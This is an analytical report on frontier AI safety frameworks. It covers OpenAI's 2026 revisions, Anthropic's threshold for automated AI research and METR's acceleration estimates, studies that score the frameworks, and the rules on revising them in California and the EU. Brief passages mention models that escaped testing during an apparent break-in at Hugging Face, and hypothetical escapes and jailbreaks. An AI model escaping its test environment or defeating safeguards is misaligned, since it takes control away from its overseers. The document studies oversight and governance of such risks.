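The cause of OpenAI's 2026 changes is still uncertain, even though the public record is unusually full. OpenAI named the Hugging Face incident first when it explained its new approach on 18 August. At a briefing the same day, it stressed that the measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach and were part of a broader tightening as models improved. Both may have contributed, but it matters which was more important, because a company that tightens its rules only after a public embarrassment will miss the failures that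 stay private.

Reports about OpenAI's internal affairs also don't settle whether the rewrite will weaken or strengthen the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the disclosure. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Readers may suspect a weaker framework if they believe the newspaper or expect a stronger one if they believe the company, and Version 2 is equally compatible with both views.

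OpenAI may have better evidence, because it has undertaken to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Those records could show whether anyone cited a test result when OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, or had proposed before the models escaped that the safeguards cover testing too. OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing them.

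## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a share-offering document that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It had last reworded the threshold in July, and the change could only make it harder to meet. METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold when it made that change.

Anthropic worries that AI that speeds up AI research could bring on every other danger in its policy before anyone has prepared. It added the threshold in October 2024 and has since reworded it four times.

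### Four wordings

| Version | What meets the threshold | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Lower level: a model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Upper level: a model can dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | None given for this threshold |
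| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Models could replace all research staff at competitive cost; or progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant AI help, plausibly because of automation, and could accelerate further | To match Anthropic's underlying intent better |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest extended pace achieved without significant AI help, and further acceleration must seem likely | Steady or slowing progress might have counted |

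Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) required ASL-3 security at the lower of its two levels, along with a written case that the company had made the risk from misaligned goals acceptably low. The upper level required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic could rule out both levels by showing that a model couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

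In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the lower level. It didn't explain why in its log, but it had complained that month about how subjective its assessments were becoming. The new wording referred to a historical pace of progress, which is at least a quantity. But it was flawed because it defined the threshold by what "a model" could do, while the pace of progress also depends on staff and computing power. In the same version, Anthropic added that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

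Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) separated two ways of meeting the threshold. In the first, the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. A doubling that came only from hiring more people or buying more chips would no longer meet the threshold.

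In July, Anthropic did not change the first route but tightened the second. It said people had asked whether steady or slowing progress would cross the threshold if it were still much faster than progress without AI. Anthropic decided that it would not, because such a trend might simply continue. The company wants to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace, but it concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

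### What a doubled pace means

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, from three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, so doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. A pace *r* times normal gives a yearly gain of 9 to the power *r*.

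A factor of 1.97, which METR later calculated from Anthropic's private figures, would give about 76 (9 to the power 1.97). This is only an illustration, because the ninefold baseline is an example and METR's figure comes from a different measure, but it shows how close 1.97 is to the threshold.

Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that better algorithms are only one source of progress. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still grows threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold to reach the 81-fold total, which means making three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra uses a range of two to three years.

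Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the square root of each. Tripling that speed with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Her range of two to three for the speed-up therefore becomes four to nine for labour, and she raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from their internal models.

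Cotra calls these numbers very uncertain, but the argument shows why reports of large productivity gains don't settle whether Anthropic has met its threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it adds that this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Even if engineers were eight times as productive, the overall pace of progress might not have doubled.

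### The evidence from February to August 2026

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

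METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, as did the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which can reveal faster research before it produces better models.

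The evidence changed in April with the release of Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that model, discusses estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If the trend is split at Opus 4.6, the index rises 4.28 times as fast afterwards as before. That ratio is far above two, but it depends heavily on a single model released two months after Opus 4.6, and one large jump is weak evidence of a lasting change of pace.

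In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said leading indicators showed an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes this as a comparison with the research Anthropic could have done without AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it thought its models had become a key reason the faster trend continued.

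The private version of the report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic wrote that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

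"Less than 2" correctly described Anthropic's best estimate but was misleading, because readers couldn't tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97, and 1.97 leaves almost no room for error. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that traces the later filings, reports that METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the threshold, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

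### METR's October assessment

METR also measured the acceleration itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

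METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The published evidence rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Estimate | Factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025, compared with the earlier trend | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
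| The same comparison under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offered two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

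Much of the result depends on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a trend that is unchanged except for a single jump at Mythos. The recent internal models make that reading hard to defend, and they raise the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

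Outsiders cannot check the rest of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is legitimate, since a method for faster AI research would be dangerous if a careless competitor had it. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

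The redactions matter most for the last part of the threshold, which is whether the trend is likely to bring even greater acceleration. Cotra's argument about ideas running out is one reason to doubt that it will, because AI would have to help researchers more and more just to maintain the faster pace. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

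### The November determination

Zinner compared Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, with two amendments. In the first version, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

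METR published its assessment three days later. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the document again to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed the statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and the implications, and would publish more.

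The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, appears to conflict with this. In it, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. It also judged that the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research staff. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The system card assesses one model, while the filing concerns the pace of research, and the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it merely expects.

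Acting on expectations makes sense because benchmark scores appear only after the research that produced them. A developer that waited for the scores would always recognise an acceleration late, as Anthropic admits it has done. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. It also hasn't explained what changed between "may imminently meet" on 2 November and "have met" eight days later.

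Forecasts of this kind have also been unreliable. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These errors suggest that Anthropic should state what result would show its own forecast to be wrong, though they don't suggest that it is exaggerating, since both forecasts were too low. For example, Anthropic would have reason to withdraw the determination if the next two or three models improved at the old pace.

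Crossing the threshold has less effect than it would have in 2025. Version 2.1 required at least ASL-4 security after a dramatic acceleration. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, tests of its models' alignment, and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. The stronger protections are now only recommendations for the industry as a whole. The determination could also trigger Anthropic's promises to delay development, depending on its competitors, but the passages of the filing that Zinner quotes don't address this.

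### Repair or retreat

The July revision may have been a good-faith correction, or Anthropic may have raised the threshold as its models approached it. Anthropic only added conditions in July, so anything that meets the July wording also meets the April wording. The reverse is not true, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Fastest sustained pace before AI helped | Pace now without AI | Actual pace now | Doubled under 3.1? | Doubled under 3.4? |
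|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 10 | 5 | 10 | Yes | No |
| AI speeds up steady progress | 10 | 10 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| AI more than replaces a temporary boost | 15 | 10 | 20 | Yes | No |

The first row is the case Anthropic described, and Anthropic's objection is sound. The threshold is meant to detect a runaway process, and progress at an unchanged pace is not one, even if AI is doing half the work. A company that finds such a fault in its threshold should correct it.

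The third row is harder to defend. Suppose a new training method raises the pace from 10 to 15 for three generations of models and then stops helping, while AI pushes the pace to 20. Without AI the pace would be back at 10, so AI has doubled it, and progress is faster than before. The July wording excludes this case because 20 is less than twice 15, although Anthropic's explanation concerned only steady or slowing progress.

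This case resembles Anthropic's account of 2025, in which other factors started the acceleration and AI helped to sustain it. A faster trend in 2025 could count towards the historical baseline if it lasted for three generations and Anthropic judged that AI had not contributed significantly to it. Counting it would raise the pace needed to meet the threshold.

Anthropic could also have fixed the problem with a smaller change. Either requiring further acceleration to seem likely or adding the historical baseline would have excluded a steady trend that was expected to stay steady. Adding both made the threshold harder to meet than the stated problem required.

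The timing also raises the question of whether the latest estimates influenced the change. The new wording took effect a week before 15 July, the date METR had considered plausible for crossing the threshold. Anthropic attributed the change to "further issues that have come up in discussion", but did not say whether anyone in that discussion had seen those estimates. A rule against loosening a threshold when models are close to it would have avoided this question.

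Anthropic's later actions are the best evidence for the innocent explanation. It gave METR unusual access to the relevant data, and four months after the revision it declared the threshold met, although it could have relied on its finding about Mythos 5.2 and waited. These actions don't prove good faith, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose important risks. But a company trying to avoid the threshold would probably have made more use of the uncertainty in the data.

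The July revision seems to have gone too far. Anthropic identified a real fault and corrected it in the direction that suited the company, at a time when it should have been especially reluctant to do so. The public record doesn't show that Anthropic made the change to avoid crossing the threshold.

### Whether an older wording would have been met sooner

The threshold would probably not have been met much sooner under the April wording. Both versions require progress to be twice as fast as it would be without AI, and METR's figures suggest that this condition is harder to meet than the one Anthropic added in July. If the earlier pace was 10, the current pace is 20, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 12, and the current pace is about 1.7 times that. If AI still accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, the overall pace would have to reach about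 27 to be double the pace without AI.

This calculation is rough, and it depends on a disputed reading of the policy. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She compared the current pace with the fastest pace before AI contributed much, and asked whether automation was a plausible cause of the difference. Her reading is reasonable, because Anthropic would hardly need a separate condition about causes if its baseline already excluded everything AI had contributed. Careful readers could therefore disagree about whether the same data met the threshold.

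The April wording would have made one part of the November determination easier, because Anthropic would have had to expect only that the trend *could* lead to further acceleration. A company that already uses its models to help build their successors could easily meet that condition. But the doubling was the harder condition, and Anthropic's best estimate in the August report was still just below a factor of two.

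The February wording might have been met earlier, because it used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Compared with the years before those models became common, the rate of progress may have doubled well before anyone suspected that AI was responsible. Whether this would have met the threshold depends on how one reads the requirement that "a model" produce the acceleration.

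The 2025 wording would have been the most demanding for Anthropic, mainly because version 2.1 required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Since February 2026, the threshold has counted as met only if Anthropic determines that it has been. In August the company privately thought it plausible that the acceleration exceeded a factor of two. If "dramatic acceleration" meant roughly the same thing in 2025, the earlier wording would have required Anthropic to treat the upper level as crossed three months before it announced that it had met the threshold.

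## What outside studies of the frameworks measured

Outside researchers have scored safety frameworks on dozens of criteria, but none of the main scoring studies directly measures whether a developer has said what would prove its thresholds wrong. Researchers who compared successive versions of the frameworks found that developers often weaken commitments without telling readers.

### Sixty-five criteria

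The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped under four dimensions of equal weight.

A company scores 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework never mentions the subject, 10 if it barely acknowledges it, and 100 if it could hardly do better. Promises that use "may" score lower than promises that use "will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. It also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati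 company that came third.

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best provision from the twelve companies for each criterion would score 54.

| Dimension | Median | Best combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
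| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest two causes for the low scores. Most developers haven't adopted good governance practices that already exist. For risk analysis, the methods may not exist yet, which would explain why even the best provisions combined reach only 39 per cent.

Risk analysis includes setting a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on this. OpenAI, for example, says how much damage counts as severe harm, but not how likely such harm would have to be before it was unacceptable. Without a stated likelihood, it is much harder to prove a threshold wrong. Suppose researchers showed that models just below a threshold carried a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe each year. The threshold would clearly be too high if the developer had promised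 to stay below one in a million. But a developer that had promised only to avoid "unacceptable" risk could reply that one in a thousand was acceptable.

### The criteria closest to revising evidence

Four of the 65 criteria measure something close to whether a framework states what evidence would revise it. The weights in the table are products of the study's own weightings.

| What earns credit | Share of overall score | Best result |
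|---|---|---|
| Justifying which dangers are left out, with extra credit for saying what would bring one in | 5% | OpenAI, 50% |
| Updating threat models when open-ended testing finds something new | 0.6% | NVIDIA, 10% |
| Stating the assumptions behind protections against misaligned models, and testing them | 0.75% | Google DeepMind, 50% |
| Updating threat models when new dangers appear after release | 0.6% | Meta, 75% |

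The last three together make up only about 2 per cent of the overall score, and they mostly concern dangers the developer has missed. A company could get full marks on all four without naming any observation that would lead it to raise or lower an existing threshold.

Two relevant passages earned credit under a different heading, the monitoring of safeguards. Meta's first framework said that watching its models in use would help it to assess "the efficacy of our Framework", and that it would update the framework based on what it saw, but it did not specify which observations would lead to an update. Anthropic's version 2.2 required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a deployed system was operating within the accepted range of risk, but this requirement applied to the individual system, not to the framework. Each company scored 50 per cent, and badly placed thresholds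 would not have lowered either score.

### Weakening without an explanation

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, which let the researchers compare versions.

In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement. xAI also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

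Google DeepMind widened the scope of its framework in version 3, but Stelling and colleagues found that it had also made several commitments vaguer:

- It replaced a list of the evidence it would draw on after release, such as misuse incidents and continued testing, with the phrase "post-market monitoring".
- Its safety cases "will be updated" through attack testing and revised threat models became "may be updated if deemed necessary".
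- It merged two cybersecurity thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, into one without them.
- It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

It could also now consider how much risk its model added compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy. The first two changes matter most for revision. The earlier text described the kinds of evidence that would lead the company to rethink its case for a model's safety, but the later text left this to the company's discretion.

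Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons have limits, because a developer may write less while doing more, or may have learned that an old commitment was a bad one. They object that when a developer gives no reason for a change, outsiders can't tell whether it learned something or is backing away from its commitments. They cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as a better example because it came with a long public explanation, even though it removed the promise to pause.

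### Counting the changes nobody announced

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested seven developers' explanations of twelve framework revisions, covering 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change if it altered who or what a commitment covers, when it applies, how firmly it binds, what the developer discloses or what must happen next. For each change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

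xAI published no account of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 changes, and in 64 per cent of cases the account didn't tell readers what had changed and which way. That figure includes changes that a developer mentioned only vaguely. Microsoft, for instance, used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog says that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", from which nobody could tell that reviews had become rarer. If vague mentions count as disclosure, the silent share falls to 30 per cent.

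Of the existing commitments that changed, 75 per cent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. This figure makes the changes look worse than they were because it leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. When those are included, just under half of all the changes weakened something. Zhu also counted commitments as weaker if they became stronger in one way and weaker in another, but removing those cases only lowers the 75 per cent to 70.

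Developers were less likely to make clear that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one. Under the stricter standard, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Developers were about as likely to mention the general area of the commitment in both cases, so the figures under the lenient standard were close, at 33 and 30 per cent.

The main reason for caution is that Claude models and Zhu, who wrote the rules, did all the coding. The models made the first pass and carried out all the independent checks, and Zhu settled the disputes. Anthropic, whose policy is in the sample, makes the models. They agreed well with Zhu about whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger, but much less about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 75 per cent figure is more reliable than the 64 per cent one.

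Stelling and colleagues were right that Anthropic explained the biggest change in its version 3.0, but Zhu found that Anthropic's account, at more than 14,000 words, did not fully identify 58 of the version's 86 changes. It did not list, for example, the removal of Anthropic's promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for five of its other revisions but not for this one, the largest.

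A redline would not have supplied the missing reasons. Zhu traced five changes from version 3.0 to 3.1, and the redline showed all of them, but Anthropic did not state the direction of two of them in anything it published. To tell whether evidence led to a revision, an outsider needs a complete list of changes and a reason for each, but Zhu scored only whether the list was complete.

### Rubrics, catalogues and report cards

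Before SaferAI's study, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, but it didn't grade any. Stelling and colleagues found broad criteria such as "robustness" useful for naming what matters, but thought they left open which practices would satisfy them. Assessors would have the same problem with revision clauses. One might call a framework robust because the developer reviews it every year, while another might want to know what the review would look for.

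METR quotes the frameworks side by side to show what they have in common, but doesn't score them. One common element it identifies is "updating policies over time", which it defines as an intention to update periodically, with a procedure for doing so. A developer can satisfy this definition with a date and a list of approvers, without mentioning evidence.

The newest grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks, and they match SaferAI's four dimensions. Reviewers chose their own weights within each area, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed or which indicators influenced their grades.

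The reviewers' main complaint about revision was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to pause, which one reviewer called a "moving goalpost". They also criticised the lack of numerical thresholds, and the institute recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. A number tied to a stated level of risk would be an improvement, because evidence about the risk could then show that the number was wrong. The index has no indicator for whether a company says what evidence would show that.

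The developers have given their own account of thresholds through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are the developers. Stelling and colleagues cite two of its papers. In a 2024 brief, the Forum stressed that frameworks must prepare for abilities and risks that don't exist yet. In a 2025 report on thresholds, it warned that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. These points explain why thresholds are uncertain and why developers want them to be flexible, but neither is evidence that a threshold is set at the right level. The point about competitors would apply just as well to a threshold that was far too high.

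### Why the scores differ

Five developers appear in all three studies that produced numbers or grades. The last column adds up every revision Zhu traced for each developer, so the total partly depends on how often the developer revised its framework.

| Developer | SaferAI score, 65 criteria | Index grade for frameworks, 2026 | Commitments weakened / strengthened / added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 103 / 14 / 48 |
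| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 30 / 2 / 10 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 11 / 13 / 57 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 23 / 17 / 19 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 43 / 23 / 22 |

The companies rank in almost the same order in the first two columns. But the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent assessments would be.

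The scores differ because the studies used different standards. SaferAI's benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and Anthropic's 34 per cent means that it falls far short of what a nuclear operator might have to document. The index's reviewers used their own judgement of what each letter grade should mean, and they also gave credit for things outside the frameworks' text. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba Cloud has published a framework, but each received a D- for frameworks, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

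Meta and Google DeepMind rank in opposite order in the two columns. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because it described its threat scenarios in more detail and used less discretionary language, but one point means little on a scale where many steps are 25 points. The index's reviewers also praised Meta's threat modelling, but thought it handled chemical and biological risks poorly, and they credited Google DeepMind for tying its thresholds to recognised levels of security. By the time of the index, Meta had also replaced the framework that SaferAI scored.

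Anthropic comes first in both rankings and also has by far the most weakened commitments. Both can be true because a high score reflects what a framework contains at one moment, and a company that begins with many detailed promises has more to weaken. SaferAI also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which came before the rewrite.

Opinions of that rewrite vary even more than the scores. One of the index's reviewers thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", while GovAI favoured it on balance for its honesty. Zhu counted 56 commitments that the rewrite weakened and 4 that it strengthened. These judgements are compatible, because a company can be candid about its reasons while promising much less, and the reviewer was worried about the example the rewrite set for other developers.

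### Precise thresholds in the wrong place

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether commitments were present, not the quality of those commitments. A company could score well for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold too high to identify a dangerous model before release.

One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improving AI is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. This figure helped OpenAI score 25 per cent on numerical thresholds, the highest score any company received. But the criterion rewards having a measurable number, whether or not it leaves enough time to act, so a half or a tenth would presumably have scored just as well.

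Anthropic received the only perfect score on any criterion, for how often it tested its models. Version 2.2 required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every six months. This schedule had been safe only with a sixfold buffer, which Anthropic dropped in 2024, before it received the score. Anthropic also dropped the fourfold trigger in version 3.0, and Zhu found that it did not mention this in its account of the revision.

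Scoring for precision can also penalise a developer that corrects a mistake. Until September 2025, Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the pace of progress as an example of what would meet its threshold for AI research. It then removed the figure, and its score fell. Removing it was right if the company had learned that a doubling was the wrong level, but the company said in its announcement only that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Five months later, Anthropic adopted a doubling as its own threshold without explaining why. Under a scheme that rewards numbers, Google DeepMind loses marks and Anthropic gains them, although neither has published evidence about whether a doubling is the right threshold.

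## What the law requires when a framework changes

California and the European Union have rules on how developers explain changes to a safety framework, and New York will have them from 1 January 2027. None of these rules requires a developer to state in advance what evidence would show that a threshold is wrong. The EU rules come closest, because they list events that should lead a developer to reassess its framework before the yearly review is due.

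### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the largest developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

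The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the legislature didn't define "material modification", so the developer makes the first judgement. A sensible test would be whether the change alters what the developer has to do, or when. Anthropic's July 2026 change to its research threshold would be material by that test, but a company could easily call such a change a clarification. The deadline is also fairly loose, since a developer could apply a weaker rule for up to a month before the public saw it. Anthropic, by contrast, promises to publish each new version of its voluntary policy by the day it takes effect.

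The legislature didn't specify what a justification must contain either. Suppose a developer raised its biological threshold, so that fewer models needed safeguards, and explained that its understanding of the risk had improved. On a literal reading, that explanation would count as a justification, although it cites no finding anyone could check. The developer could also write that the safeguards cost too much or that a rival had dropped them. The state's Attorney General, who enforces the Act, might argue that an empty explanation isn't a justification, but the text gives little support for demanding data.

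Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could therefore break the law by justifying a framework change with new evidence about threats when its real concern was a release date. Proving that would probably require internal records or a whistleblower.

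The Act requires every framework to cover how the developer revises it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". The natural reading of "any" is that a developer must describe whatever criteria it has, so a developer with none can meet the requirement by describing only its approval process.

Even on that reading, a developer that has privately agreed on what would make it revise its compliance framework must describe those criteria in the framework. It may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must then describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If a framework contains neither criteria nor a notice of redaction, a reader can infer that the developer either has no criteria or is breaking the law.

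The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the Act against ten principles and finds only partial or vague alignment, because developers disclose what they intend to do without having to show that they can do it.

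Better inspection would solve only part of the problem, because a company can comply perfectly with a badly placed threshold.

The Act also makes specific promises risky. If a developer promised to lower a test's pass mark after a particular laboratory result, and then delayed, it could face a penalty for not following its own framework. Promising to update the framework "as appropriate" would carry almost no risk. A cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer promise, even though outsiders need a specific one.

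### The European Union

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Developers can sign the Code to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that the Code is voluntary and that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Meta declined to sign, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), so it has not accepted the Code's rules on revision.

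Signatories must attach a changelog to every update of their framework, describing "how and why" it changed. Since every update needs one, nobody has to decide which changes are material. As in California, the reason given does not have to be based on evidence.

Signatories must also assess the whole framework every 12 months, counting from a model's release, or sooner if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or their adherence to it has been or will be materially undermined. The Code gives three examples of such grounds. The illustrations in the table are invented.

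| Ground for an early assessment | Illustration | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The developer will materially change how it builds models, and could foresee that this would make a model's risk unacceptable | A company lets its models train their successors with little supervision | 3 |
| Serious incidents or near misses, involving the developer's own models or similar ones, probably indicate an unacceptable risk | A rival's similar model escapes from its test environment | 3 |
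| A model's risks change materially, for example because safeguards weaken or the model develops new capabilities or tendencies | A new jailbreak defeats classifiers that used to hold | 3 |

Each ground is a recognisable kind of event that prompts a review. None reaches 4, because the Code doesn't specify which part of the framework would change or in which direction, and experts could disagree about whether a change was "material". The ground about incidents is the most useful because it covers near misses and other companies' models, so a review can happen before a developer has a serious incident of its own.

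There is a strong case that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face met that ground, and not only for OpenAI. Any signatory with a similar model would have had reason to check whether its own framework covered testing. The Code sets no deadline for starting an early assessment and requires only that any resulting update follow "without undue delay".

The grounds mostly describe a framework that was adequate until something changed, so they fit less well when a framework was wrong from the start. If a laboratory study showed that a threshold had always been too high, a developer reading the Code literally could reply that nothing had been undermined. The reply would be weak, because signatories accept that they should read the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk. But it would be simpler to mention the case directly. All three examples also concern too little protection,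 so evidence that a threshold was too cautious could wait for the yearly assessment.

Another part of the Code could generate better evidence for revising a framework. Signatories sort risks into tiers, which are much like thresholds, and estimate when they will first have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must justify these estimates and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind them.

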